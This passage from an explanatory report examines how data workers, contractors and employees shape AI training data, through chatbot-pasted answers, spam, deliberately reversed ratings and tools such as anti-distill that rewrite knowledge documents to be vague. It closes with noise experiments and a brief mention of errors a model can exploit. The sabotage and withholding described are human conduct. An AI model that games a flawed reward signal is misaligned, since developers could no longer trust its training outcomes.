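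Xu and Malkin could not confirm who had used a chatbot, and looser rules would have given different numbers. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a Prolific pilot in which 45% of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open question, but people also copy text to look up a word or paste from their own notes.

Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced suspected AI use, but some workers evidently still avoided doing the task. About 29% of those participants gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policies. Another 14% or so left no keystroke data, perhaps because they had disabled the tracking.

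Unusually fast work may be a poor sign of AI use. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed researchers who collect written answers from crowdworkers. Of the 44 who had noticed AI use, 28 had treated such speed as a sign of it. Yet the workers Xu and Malkin suspected of using AI typically took about ten minutes, compared with six for everyone else, although this difference could be due to chance. Velutharambath and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet reliably tell genuine written answers from AI-assisted ones. Six of the 44 had kept suspected AI text in their data without marking it.

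Automatic detectors have even less text to analyze in ratings. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) points out that developers designed detectors for long passages, whereas survey answers are short and scattered. A click on answer A or B has no writing style to detect. About half of the assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found involved choices, ratings or exact answers, which Prolific's detector doesn't check.

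One result suggests that gold questions may work better against chatbot users than one would expect. Xu and Malkin included a multiple-choice question to test whether people had understood the survey. All three chatbots they tried got it right, but only 67% of the suspected AI users did, compared with 91% of the others. The suspects may have used a chatbot for the written answers and clicked through the rest at random, in which case a data firm could catch them with easy gold questions.

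### Spam in Scale AI's work for Google

Scale AI recruited contributors to train Google's models through a programme called Bulba Experts. The business magazine Inc. obtained internal documents from March 2023 to April 2024 that describe contributors "writing gibberish, writing incorrect information, GPT-generated thought processes". *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, Landymore's summary of Inc.'s findings, reports that many of these spammers still got paid. Google wanted people with relevant degrees, but a former manager said that nobody checked whether contributors had them. The manager's team once received 800 spammers in one batch.

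The spammers' stake was money, and nothing suggests that they cared whether Google's models succeeded. They also had little to lose, since some whom Scale removed came back by disguising their location. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts on Outlier, a platform that Scale owns, and on similar sites. Firms pay according to the country where a worker supposedly lives, so a European account can be worth buying. A firm may therefore receive labels from someone other than the person whose qualifications it checked.

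Scale used crude measures against spammers. In memos, it told staff to reject or remove contributors from Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela, which would have excluded honest workers too. It also advised supervisors to check submissions with ZeroGPT, a tool meant to detect AI-generated text.

A Scale spokesperson told Inc. that the story was full of inaccuracies and that the company had clear safeguards to remove spam before customers received anything. This is compatible with the documents, which describe what contributors submitted rather than what Google received. If a fifth of submissions were spam, the delivered data would be about 2% spam if reviewers removed 90% of it, and 11% if they removed half. No public figures show how much spam reviewers removed. Scale had just sold a 49% stake to Meta for $14 billion, so it had an obvious interest in defending its filters, while former contractors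 may have had grievances.

The case provides evidence of large-scale, low-effort labelling, but not of any effect on a trained model. Inc., as quoted by Arnold (2025) in *AI Management*, only asks whether unqualified workers had made Google's data less reliable. Landymore wonders whether the spam explains some of the poor answers in Google's AI search summaries, but gives no evidence that it does. Establishing a connection would require training similar models with and without the suspect labels and comparing them.

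### Dismissals and sabotage among AI trainers

OpenAI uses contractors to rate and criticise ChatGPT's answers, on projects that can involve more than ten thousand people. Cox (2026) interviewed three of these contractors for *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, published by the news site 404 Media. Two said firms had dismissed people for using AI. One of the three admitted using it and showed Cox what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work.

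This contractor had wanted "a little boost" and found no joy in the job or sense of contributing to society. The contractor apparently wanted to make tedious work easier, not to harm the model. Two of the contractors worked for Mercor, which said that its contracts forbid using AI and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used it. Slashdot's *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired For Using AI To Train the AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI declined to comment.

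The firms rely on other contractors to catch those who use AI. According to an internal document, automatic detectors are unreliable, so these reviewers must not use them and should judge the overall pattern instead. Signs include repeated words, AI-style punctuation and very fast work. Reviewers must not tell a contractor what made them suspicious, since that would help people hide their AI use. This secrecy also makes it harder for a wrongly accused contractor to answer the charge. When two of Xu and Malkin's researchers judged survey answers by eye, a fifth of the people they suspected had neither shown the telltale copying and pasting nor admitted using AI.

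Dismissing a contractor also leaves the ratings they have already submitted in place, unless the firm discards them. If it doesn't, OpenAI's models may have learned from ratings generated by other models but labelled as human judgement. Cox's interviews and documents make this a reasonable worry, but they don't measure any change in ChatGPT.

A fourth contractor, who had trained models for various AI companies, told Cox that they either picked answers at random, which is low-effort labelling, or deliberately picked the worst one, which is misreporting. First-hand admissions of misreporting are rare. The contractor had felt guilty about doing such work at first and, in a passage that Slashdot quotes, said that it felt like "getting paid to make AI worse". This sounds more like an objection to the technology than a plan to protect a job or an income.

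The contractor also doubted that it made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating. The Bradley–Terry formula supports that doubt. In the rent example, if one rater in 300 always picks the worse answer, the fitted reward difference falls only from 0.99 to 0.98. But hundreds of people don't usually rate the same pair. If only one or two others see it, a false rating may well survive, though it would be one wrong label among thousands of mostly honest ones.

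This contractor mixed sabotage with random clicking, which makes the labels harder to repair and the motive harder to spot. A rater who always picked the worst answer would be easy to catch with gold questions, and a firm could still use their labels by reversing them.

### Google's raters and an automatic replacement

Raters at GlobalLogic, a Google contractor, rated, rewrote and tested answers from Google's chatbot, Gemini, and its search summaries, AI Overviews. *Over 200 Google AI raters laid off* (Goreja, 2025), a summary of an investigation by the magazine Wired, reports that more than 200 of them lost their jobs without warning in August 2025. Internal documents seen by Wired suggested that GlobalLogic was training a Google AI system to do the rating automatically. Some workers believed they were training their own replacement.

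Others thought the company was punishing them for complaining. They had tried to form a union, and at least two filed complaints of retaliation with the US labour relations board. Months earlier, in February, Fortune (2025) had covered allegations that GlobalLogic restricted workers' use of its internal chat spaces after one of them circulated a union survey about pay. GlobalLogic told one dismissed rater only that the project was being scaled down. Any or all of these explanations could be true.

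No rater is on record as having withheld knowledge, though one might expect it in this workplace if fear of replacement leads people to do so. The distortions raters described came from how the firm organised the work. One said the time allowed for each task had fallen from 30 minutes to 15, in which raters had to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words. Another, Rebecca Jackson-Artis, said a supervisor told her to get the numbers done and not worry about what she was putting out. She had to enter details of chemotherapy for bladder cancer, a subject she knew little about. Both accounts come from a Guardian investigation reproduced in casilli.fr's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025).

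When two raters disagreed, they had to meet and settle on an answer. One worker said that the more domineering of the two bullied the other into changing their rating. The records would then show agreement where there had been none, which would mislead a firm that pays raters for agreeing or treats agreement as a sign of quality. A rater with a strong stake in the outcome could also use these meetings to have their own rating counted twice.

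Google told the Guardian that the ratings help to measure how well its systems work but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". It had given TechCrunch a similar statement earlier, according to Android Authority. Even if this is accurate, the ratings could still have a good deal of indirect influence. A company that uses ratings to choose between two versions of a chatbot will release the worse one if the ratings are inaccurate enough. An automatic rater trained on human ratings could also repeat the raters' mistakes long after they had left.

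Google has an interest in playing down the raters' influence, particularly when the raters complain about their working conditions, while the raters have an interest in emphasising it. The case shows that the raters faced the threat of replacement and that the firm rushed the work, but not that the threat changed anybody's ratings or that the ratings made any model worse.

### Why press cases can't show frequency

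Press investigations can prove that something happens, but not how often, because journalists don't hear from a random selection of contractors. Cox's interview, for example, makes it hard to deny that raters sometimes sabotage training, but it doesn't show how common this is. Someone who has just lost a job or feels guilty about the work has a reason to talk. A contractor who rates answers carefully and is happy with the pay has little reason to, and may breach a contract by doing so. Leaked documents are skewed in a similar way, because managers write memos about spam when there is a lot of it and seldom when there is little.

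The errors can also go the other way. A saboteur who is never caught and never confesses doesn't appear in any investigation.

Even an exact count of dismissals would not show how common AI use was. One of Cox's contractors said that "tons" of people had been caught in a group of thousands. Suppose the true number was 100 out of 10,000. The share who used AI could then have been 1% if the firm caught them all, or 20% if it caught one in twenty.

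Asking whether something has ever happened also produces a much more alarming figure than asking how often it happens. In the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 44 of the 100 researchers with relevant experience had noticed AI use in their data, which doesn't mean that AI wrote 44% of the data. Sehgal and colleagues' figures of 68% and 1% describe the same 408 people. Surveys of data workers can reach people who would never contact a journalist, but they rely on respondents to admit what they did. A reliable rate requires checking a sample of finished work.

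### Paying people to make a model fail

Humanity's Last Exam is one of the few collections of paid expert work that outsiders have checked in this way. The non-profit Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released it in 2025 as a test of very difficult academic questions. They offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Contributors could also become co-authors of the paper. Human reviewers considered a question only if leading AI models had failed to answer it.

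The contributors therefore had a stake in current models failing. This is a sensible way to find hard questions, but a model can also be marked wrong because the official answer is wrong. Reviewers might not notice the error, because their instructions didn't require them to verify an author's full reasoning if that would take more than five minutes.

FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory that builds AI tools for scientists, audited the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions in July 2025. It used its own AI research tool and human experts to estimate that published research directly contradicted about 29% of the official answers, with a margin of error of about 4 points. One question asked which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002. The official answer was oganesson, an artificial element that probably isn't a gas. Scientists have made only a handful of oganesson atoms, each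 lasting less than a thousandth of a second.

FutureHouse's tools compete on tests like this one, so it had some interest in finding fault with the answers. The exam's organisers later commissioned their own review of questions in biology, chemistry and health, and the experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. The true error rate is uncertain, but both figures are high for an answer key.

The experts who wrote the bad questions may have been honest. Suppose experts write 1,000 questions in good faith and get 50 of the official answers wrong. If AI models correctly answer 90% of the other 950, they fail 95 sound questions. They are also marked wrong on all 50 flawed ones, because their answers don't match the key. Keeping only the questions the models fail leaves 145, of which 34% are flawed, although the experts' original error rate was only 5%. If the models improve and answer 97%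 of the sound questions, only about 29 of those remain alongside the same 50 flawed ones, and nearly two-thirds of the remaining questions are flawed.

The payment rule rewards question writers for ambiguous wording and obscure traps, and gives them no reason to look for their own mistakes once the models have failed a question. The audit can't distinguish deliberate tricks from honest errors.

Humanity's Last Exam was intended to measure models rather than train them, so the flawed answers found in the audit aren't evidence of harm to any trained model. But developers also look for their models' failures during training. One of the GlobalLogic raters said she was occasionally asked to stump the model. Training a model on questions collected this way would penalise it for correct answers wherever the answer key was wrong.

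A developer could reduce the problem by paying only after a second expert has worked out the answer without seeing the official one. If this check caught 40 of the 50 flawed questions in the example, the share of wrong answers would fall from 34% to about 10%. The second expert would need a flat fee, since a bonus for each approved question would give both experts the same reason to overlook a mistake.

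## Surveys and case reports of people asked to teach AI their jobs

An audit can show that an answer is wrong, but not whether the contributor meant it to be. Researchers can also ask contributors what they think they are training and whether they hold anything back. But the organisations that pay for such surveys often have a product or cause to promote, so a striking percentage may mean much less than it seems to, depending on who answered and what they were asked.

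### Data workers who expect to be replaced

The Alphabet Workers Union, part of the Communications Workers of America, and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers in 2025. Their report, *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, found that 52% of the workers believed they were training AI to replace other workers' jobs, and 36% believed they were training it to replace their own.

The union tested the questionnaire on its members, then posted it on social media and passed it around worker networks between April and July. This probably attracted people with grievances. Many respondents worked for GlobalLogic, whose raters were in dispute with the company over pay and later suffered large layoffs. The sample of 160 wasn't random, so the real figure could differ from the reported 36% by much more than the 7 or so points of error expected in a random sample of that size. The union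 also campaigns for better conditions, and worrying results help its case.

Some respondents had concrete reasons for their belief. A rater in Texas had rated AI tasks that were themselves about rating AI tasks. A contractor for Mercor was training a model to choose job candidates as a recruiter would. Tahlia Kirk, a technical writer at Accenture, said that her team had felt safe because the AI tool couldn't check all 400 rules in their style guide. Then the number of rules began to fall towards 200. Kirk feared that the client would eventually accept worse writing if it no longer had to pay the writers.

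Others weren't worried. A senior rater who worked on Google projects thought AI was great and could never truly replace their skills.

The published results don't show whether workers who expected to be replaced rated less carefully, and a bad label from one of them may have another cause, such as too little time or training. About 69% of respondents had a target time for each task, and more than half of those thought it was often too short for accurate work. They make up at least 35% of everyone surveyed, roughly the same share as expected to lose their own jobs to the AI. One worker at Telus, another of Google's contractors, described getting five minutes' pay to check a video that could last three hours. In the survey, 87% said they regularly got tasks they hadn't been adequately trained for.

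### How reluctance became hoarding

Fast Company's *More than a third of workers say they’re hoarding expertise* (2026) blames the hoarding on workers' fear of "the AI agents they're being asked to train". If that were right, withholding would be common among the people whose knowledge AI developers most want.

The figure appears to come from a survey that was mainly about stress caused by workplace technology. The research firm Attest questioned 4,000 knowledge workers in the United States, Canada, Britain and Germany in August 2025 for Adaptavist, a technology consultancy, according to Adaptavist's press release *'Quiet cracking' crisis*. Adaptavist's *Understanding the human cost of digital transformation* reports that 35% of workers said they were "reluctant to share ideas and information" because they feared that AI would replace them. That finding doesn't mention agents or training.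 Reluctant workers may also share the information anyway, especially if a manager asks.

Information Age's *Knowledge gatekeeping now rife in the workplace* then reported that more than a third of respondents were "hoarding their own expertise". Adaptavist had encouraged this reading by writing of "gatekeeping" and "psychological warfare". Fast Company's headline presented what respondents had said they felt as something they had done, and referred to AI agents instead of the colleagues who might have received the information.

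Another result from the same survey suggests that AI is only part of the explanation. Some 38% of workers were reluctant to train colleagues in areas they considered personal strengths, a finding that isn't specific to AI. People guarded their expertise long before chatbots existed, like the machinists who hid their better methods from management. If Attest asked people to agree or disagree with a statement that already included the reason, some may have agreed because they dislike sharing and found the reason plausible. The randomised experiment by Cullen and colleagues is better evidence that awareness of AI training makes people less forthcoming, because it had a control group.

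### What counts as sabotage

The best-known figures on sabotage come from Writer, a company that sells AI agents to large businesses. Writer's *AI adoption in the enterprise* (2026), based on a survey of 1,200 employees and 1,200 executives in the United States and Europe, reports that 29% of employees are "actively sabotaging" their company's AI strategy. Among Generation Z, the youngest employees, the figure was 44%. Writer's press release (2026) gives three examples of sabotage: entering company information into public AI tools, using unapproved tools, and refusing to use AI. Employees who are enthusiastic about AI might well do the first two if their employer provides a bad chatbot.

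The previous year's edition gives a fuller breakdown. Writer's *Generative AI adoption in the enterprise* (2025) surveyed 800 employees in December 2024 and put the share of saboteurs at 31%. The most common acts were:

| What employees reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Entering company information into an unapproved AI tool | 27% |
| Using AI tools that the employer doesn't permit | 20% |
| Knowing about an AI security leak and not reporting it | 16% |

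About one in ten tampered with performance metrics to make AI look bad, deliberately produced poor output, refused to use AI or refused training in it. The wording doesn't make clear whether one in ten did each of these things or at least one of them. The 27% seems to be a share of all employees. If so, people who had pasted company information into an unapproved chatbot could account for nearly all of the 31%.

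The employees surveyed did not generally oppose AI. All of them already used it at work, 90% were optimistic about their company's approach to it, and 35% were paying for AI tools themselves. In the only question on sabotage that the 2025 edition prints, employees were asked why they were "working against your company's generative AI strategy", so "sabotage" may be Writer's word for what they did rather than their own.

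Fear of replacement was one of several reasons. In the first survey, 28% of the supposed saboteurs said they didn't want AI to take over their job, and the same share complained that the company's tools were poor. Angelo (2026) reports in *Gen Z workers are so fearful AI will take their job* that 30% cited fear for their job in the second survey. Multiplying these figures by the share of employees counted as saboteurs gives just under 9% of all employees in both years, or about 104 of the 1,200 in the later survey. Some of those 104 may only have used a banned chatbot.

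Writer has a commercial interest in the problem, since a company worried about unapproved tools might buy an approved one from Writer. By contrast, Gartner (2025), which sells research and advice to employers, reported that 65% of employees were excited about using AI at work and that executives were wrong to blame workers' resistance for disappointing results. In its July 2025 survey of 2,986 employees, 37% didn't use the AI available to them because their co-workers weren't using it.

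Even a deliberate effort to make an AI project fail may not affect what a model learns. For example, someone who refuses to use a chatbot gives it no feedback. Coaxing bad answers out of the chatbot or marking good answers as bad could distort the training signal if the company later trains on those sessions. The published results don't include the number of people who did either.

### Distilled colleagues in China

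In machine learning, distillation usually means training a small model to imitate a larger one. Work in China's *AI clones spark debate on workplace ethics* describes how the word came to be applied to people. In the spring of 2026, Chinese office workers began using it for training AI to imitate them, which they feared their employers would do.

The fear centred on colleague.skill, a free program by Zhou Tianyi, a 24-year-old engineer in Shanghai. Jiang reports in *Colleague Skill* that Zhou built it on a whim in under four hours. The user supplies a colleague's chat logs, work documents and a description of how that person behaves. The program turns these into a "skill", a package of instructions that an AI agent can follow to review code or write reports as the colleague would. Zhou's half-joking online description offered the tool to people whose colleague had quit and left "a mountain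 of unmaintained docs", and promised the departed colleague "cyber-immortality".

A skill is a file of instructions that an agent reads when it needs them. Unlike the other kinds of feedback discussed so far, it doesn't change the model. If an employee leaves something out, only agents that use that file are affected, and anyone who notices can add the missing rule. A developer that finds a similar gap in a trained model may have to collect new data and train it again. But the employee's motive to leave things out is at least as strong as it is with training data, because the file describes how one named person works rather than the average of thousands.

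The project collected nearly 15,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub within days, according to Caixin's *How AI Is Mining Worker Data to Reshape the Labor Market* (2026). A star is a one-click bookmark, so the count doesn't show that anyone fed in a colleague's files or that the copy could do the colleague's job. Zhou had wanted to preserve a team's knowledge and was uncomfortable when people began to talk about using the tool to "refine" their colleagues.

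Work in China describes a company in Shandong province that built an AI clone of a former employee, with that person's consent. Caixin's *When employees leave their AI clones carry on working* (2026) quotes a software engineer at a cloud provider in Seattle whose team had put its experience into skills for reviewing code. The same story follows an intern named Xu who was teaching an AI model to write scripts. In the version carried by Global Neighbours, Xu says that it was often faster to write the scripts herself, but the company wanted people who could turn their creativity into a process that the model could adopt. She suspected that the people who trained the model might be the first to become obsolete, but nothing in her account suggests that she taught it badly.

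### A tool for writing vaguely

Within a week of colleague.skill's sudden popularity, another programmer had released a countermeasure, anti-distill, for employees whose company has told them to write down what they know. The employee gives it the honest document and gets back two files, a cleaned version for the company and a private record of the original experience. According to BestHub's *When a Colleague Is Cloned into an AI, the Anti‑Distillation Skill Strikes*, the lightest setting keeps about 80% of the content and the heaviest about 40%.

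One of its examples concerns Redis, a program that websites use to hold temporary data. The original advice, translated from Chinese, is "Redis keys must have a TTL; PRs without one get sent straight back". A TTL is a time limit after which Redis deletes the data, and a PR is a proposed change to the code. The cleaned version is "Caching follows team standards". That is true and sounds professional, but a newcomer who reads it won't know to set a time limit. The tool also cleans up descriptions of personality. In another example, it changes a note that someone always looks for outside causes and never admits fault into a note that they first establish the full background.

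This is a very pure form of withholding. In the example of Ana and Ben, neither would have hidden anything if hiding had cost them more than 12 each. The tool reduces that cost to almost nothing because it rewrites a document in a few minutes. The employee still risks discovery. A senior engineer who reads "team standards" can ask which ones, and an agent that follows the cleaned file may approve code with no time limit, which will cause trouble for the same team later. The employee also has to show the full original to whichever AI model runs the tool.

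Very little is known about the tool's actual use. The project listing in Open Skill Index's *anti-distill-skill-sanitizer* includes a before-and-after file for "zhangsan", a Chinese equivalent of John Doe, so the paired examples are demonstrations, not documents that somebody gave an employer. No company has publicly reported receiving such a document. The tool's popularity shows that people liked the idea or found it funny, and anyone who would use it seriously has good reason to keep quiet.

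Chinese workers may also have less to fear than the jokes imply. Caixin reports that a Hangzhou court ruled against an employer that had used AI to justify a 40% pay cut, and awarded the worker 261,000 yuan (about $38,300). Song Xiaoran, a lawyer Caixin consulted, argued that employers need explicit permission to train AI on employees' data. Workers who believe a court would enforce such protections stand to lose less by teaching the system.

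### Meta records its own staff

In April 2026, Meta began installing software on its US employees' computers to record mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional screenshots. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* describes the terms of this programme, the Model Capability Initiative. Meta promised not to use the recordings in performance reviews and said it had safeguards for sensitive content. Employees in Europe were exempt because of privacy and labour laws there, but US employees could not opt out on a work laptop.

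Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, described a future in which agents would "primarily do the work" and employees would direct and review them. In the same week, Meta announced that it would lay off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce.

Several employees called the programme "dystopian" in internal messages, according to RTÉ's *Why every click you make at work could now be training your*. Others called it an "employee data extraction factory", Caixin reports. But many of the specific objections on record concern privacy. Staff asked what would happen if the software captured passwords, health information, immigration status or the personal details of Facebook users. Bosworth replied to one such question by suggesting that concerned staff could avoid checking personal email on their work computers. Meta suspended the programme after what Toohey described as a revolt.

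The protests alone can't show how much employees feared being replaced, because some people will object to being recorded whatever the recordings are for. The same problem applies to the survey respondents who refused $10 for their data.

There is no public evidence that employees worked differently while the software was running. Some probably followed Bosworth's advice about personal email, which would hardly matter for training. Others might have moved conversations to their phones or worked out difficult problems on paper. Caixin reports that Meta had started recording before it announced the programme, so the company may be able to compare the same people's work before and after they knew. But employees learned about the layoffs in the same week and might have worked differently for that reason alone.

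It is also hard to see what an employee would gain by hiding anything. Meta said its models needed examples of people moving a mouse, clicking buttons and using dropdown menus. Thousands of colleagues were supplying the same examples, so an employee who used the menus oddly would not have protected anyone's job. An engineer with a rare talent for finding faults in software would have a stronger incentive, but a recording of clicks shows which files the engineer opened, not why. It would miss most of the engineer's expertise even if the engineer worked as usual.

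### Journalists who train models

Many other people take such work without an employer's order. Gretel Kahn interviewed four journalists for the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*. Two had recently graduated and couldn't find permanent jobs in news. The other two were experienced freelancers who no longer got enough work or money from journalism.

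Khaleda Khan spent six months at Elon Musk's xAI as "an editor of a robot". She corrected transcripts, tested the chatbot Grok in Hindi and Urdu, and traced how it had arrived at invented facts about politics and crime. She wondered at the time whether she was helping to make something that would replace her. The company didn't renew her contract, and she was competing with AI as a freelancer sooner than she had expected.

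Bettina Blass, a freelance journalist in Germany since 2003, had already lost writing assignments and blamed AI. She then spent a year and a half writing rules for a tool that turns press releases and police alerts into news articles. Among other things, she taught it the inverted pyramid, the convention of putting the most important facts first. Journalism textbooks explain this, so keeping it to herself would have protected nothing. Much of what professionals teach AI systems may likewise be common knowledge in their trade that the engineers lack.

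Some experts are never asked for specialized knowledge that they could withhold. A worker with a PhD told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that the company recruited specialists in particular areas of biology, then gave them almost exactly the same tasks as people without advanced degrees.

Bisma Farooq, a freelance journalist in India, reacted most strongly against the work. She labelled data for a commission on each task, had what she called an existential crisis, and carried on because she had bills to pay. She eventually stopped taking tasks, though she formally stayed with the company. When an unhappy contributor quits, the developer loses their knowledge but doesn't receive false labels. Quitting is also much easier to admit to a reporter than doing bad work. All four people agreed to be named, and some may want similar jobs again, so one wouldn't expect to find a saboteur among them.

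Contributors can also share knowledge that isn't only theirs. RTÉ mentions reports that OpenAI asked contractors, through the data firm Handshake AI, to upload real documents, spreadsheets and code from past and current jobs. Only the contractor is paid for the upload. Colleagues whose methods are in the files may not know about it, and they would have had more reason to withhold the files than the contractor did.

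### Why people cooperate

The simplest reason is money. The data workers in the union survey earned a median of $15 an hour, or about $22,600 a year for the hours they were paid, and a quarter relied on public assistance. Such workers can seldom afford to lose work to slow down an AI. Some would also struggle to replace the job. About a third of respondents had a disability, and several valued being able to work from home around an illness or small children. For the condition for careful work, this means they have more to lose than their low wages. Khan and Darius Osborne, who checks AI-generated videos for Meta, earned more from training AI than from journalism. Blass and Farooq usually earned less, so Blass had other reasons to stay for a year and a half.

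She gave one of them herself when she told Kahn that "AI won't go back in the bottle", so a journalist might as well learn how it works. Taking the work is close to what the economic models imply for one contributor among thousands, who would lose income by refusing and change almost nothing. But people can use the same belief to excuse bad work, as the contractor who admitted to picking the worst answers may have done.

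Others cooperate because they don't think the system can replace them. Osborne often feels that he is training his replacement, but he sees AI make mistakes every day and is convinced that it is still far from matching human journalists. Farooq is sure that no machine will ever supply a real journalist's feelings. They may be right, but people who see a system's failures every day could easily underestimate how fast it is improving. Khan had considered the danger and was still surprised by the speed. If contributors tend to make this mistake, developers get more cooperation than they would from people who foresaw the outcome, but they might get less next time.

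People who plan to leave a job also have less reason to hold back when teaching AI to do it, because they have little to gain by protecting future wages there. The worker in Shandong had already left when the company built the clone, so that person couldn't lose the job to it. Data workers rarely stay long. Respondents to the union survey had been with their current employer for a median of one year, and only 21% had stayed for more than three. But people who expect to leave soon also have less to fear from failing a quality check, so a planned departure makes withholding less likely without making careful work more likely.

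Pride in their work can make raters careful even if they don't hope the company will do well. A rater at GlobalLogic wanted to do the job properly, and told the union's researchers that she had enjoyed becoming skilled at judging a chatbot's accuracy, tone and grammar. Another worker, who used to help victims of crime, volunteered for disturbing material because "someone has to train the bot" and they wanted to spare someone else from doing it.

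Employers don't always make use of this. The GlobalLogic rater enjoyed the work much less once the firm began giving her different tasks every day, few of which used the skills she had built up. Her colleague Andrew Lauzon said managers told raters to ask Gemini, Google's own model, when they didn't know something, because an hour of independent research would produce too few ratings. A conscientious rater who followed that instruction would have been sending Gemini's answers back to Google as human judgement.

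## Training experiments with corrupted labels

Random clicks and pasted chatbot answers harm a model only if enough of them remain in the training data. Researchers test how many it takes by corrupting some of the labels in a dataset, training a model on it and measuring how much worse the model performs. That number depends heavily on whether the errors are independent of one another.

### Independent errors

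Suppose careful raters prefer answer A to answer B with probability *p*. If a share *r* of all raters click at random, half of their clicks go to A, so the observed rate for A is

$$(1-r)p + \frac{r}{2}$$

If a share *e* of raters instead report the opposite of what they think, they choose A with probability 1 − *p*, and the observed rate is

$$(1-e)p + e(1-p) = (1-2e)p + e$$

With *p* = 0.7 and a share of 20%, these formulas give 0.66 for random clicking and 0.62 for reversed answers. A still wins, but its lead over an even split falls from 20 points to 16 and 12, respectively. Random clicking by 20% of raters therefore reduces A's lead as much as reversal by 10%. Reversal puts B ahead only if more than half of the raters do it. Raters who want B to win can help it more by always clicking B, as in the rent example.

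A weaker preference takes more labels to detect. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) proves that flipping each label with probability ε multiplies the average training update by 1 − 2ε without reducing its random variation. To compensate, a developer needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels, which is 2.8 times if 20% are wrong and 25 times if 40% are. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) derives the same factor for preferences that are hard for a model to distinguish.

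### Shared errors

Buying more labels helps because independent errors partly cancel out, but it doesn't remove errors that push many raters' judgements in the same direction, even if every rater works alone. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that stressful working conditions could cause such shared errors. They haven't tested this, but their reasoning applies to any shared influence, including a stake in the trained system's success or failure.

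Correlation between raters also means that a large group can provide surprisingly little information. By a standard formula, *n* raters whose errors have a correlation of ρ are worth

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent raters. If ρ is 0.1, 1,000 raters are worth about ten. AI judges have the same problem. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of errors in automatic grading, cite a finding that nine leading models together carry about two independent votes. A firm whose raters all consult chatbots may therefore be paying for far fewer opinions than it thinks.

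Even carelessness may be less random than the first formula assumes. In data on harmful content, Ghafouri and colleagues found that less consistent raters tended to see the content as less harmful (a correlation of −0.65 between inconsistency and perceived harm). Screening out such raters in advance would be difficult because no personal characteristic predicted inconsistency well.

*BA-DPO* (2026) tested how a bias shared by annotators affects training. It used 60 simulated annotators with planted biases and a dataset from real annotators, in which it examined preferences for length and formatting. With direct preference optimisation, every model learned the bias in every setting tested. A corrected version of the method removed most of it, but the researchers had chosen which features to examine. A developer who doesn't suspect that lawyers favour answers recommending lawyers wouldn't think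 to correct for that bias.

Omissions are even harder to correct. Suppose every specialist who writes a demonstration about a certain drug leaves out checking the patient's kidneys first. The model learns to give advice without that step, and ratings of its answers can't restore it. Filtering doesn't help because the data contain no wrong label, and 10,000 more demonstrations from the same kind of specialist would leave out the same step. To discover the omission, someone has to know about the step from another source or notice that patients are being harmed.

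### The cost of random labels

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) trained a small language model to write summaries and hold conversations. They treated a larger model's scores as the truth, which let them control the share of wrong preferences. They measured how often the model's answers after this training beat its answers from before it.

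When less than 30% of the labels were wrong, an increase of ten percentage points lowered this win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. This fits the formula, in which the number of labels needed rises slowly at first and then very quickly. Training still helped a little when 45% of the labels were wrong, but at 50% it made the model worse.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) imitated inattentive raters more closely. The researchers replaced some labels in a public dataset with random choices from a seven-point preference scale, trained reward models on the results and tested them on two collections of answer pairs, RewardBench and RM-Bench. The table shows how often each reward model scored the better answer higher, which guessing would achieve about 50% of the time.

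| Share of random labels | RewardBench, average | RewardBench, difficult chat questions | RM-Bench, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 84% | 73% | 65% |
| 25% | 80% | 68% | 66% |
| 50% | 76% | 64% | 63% |
| 75% | 72% | 55% | 60% |
| 100% | 53% | 44% | 45% |

A reward model can evidently tolerate a good deal of random clicking, so spam like that in Scale AI's work for Google needn't ruin a model. But accuracy on RewardBench's difficult chat questions fell more than average accuracy did, and was barely better than guessing when three-quarters of the labels were random. The researchers used a single random seed, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

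Im and Li found a similar pattern when they flipped between 0 and 50% of the labels in datasets about AI behaviour. Accuracy held up until the noise was heavy if the model already represented the two sides of a preference very differently, but began to fall sooner if it represented them similarly. Developers hire experts mainly to make close distinctions, so careless experts may do more harm than equally careless crowdworkers who sort good answers from obviously bad ones.

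These experiments add errors to data that already contain some. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels are wrong in HH-RLHF, a widely used public set of human comparisons, while Im and Li cite estimates of 25 to 30%. These estimates probably count some honest disagreement as error, but if they are even roughly right, a little more carelessness could push such a dataset into the range where Gao and colleagues saw steep losses.

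### Errors that a model can exploit

Gao and colleagues tested three kinds of noise and found that they did similar harm, so they concluded that the amount of noise mattered more than the type. Gupta and Joshi conclude the opposite from their review. Most of this disagreement comes from differences in the errors studied. Gao and colleagues used independent errors, which did not consistently reward any particular habit, while many of the studies that Gupta and Joshi reviewed involve graders with a predictable weakness.

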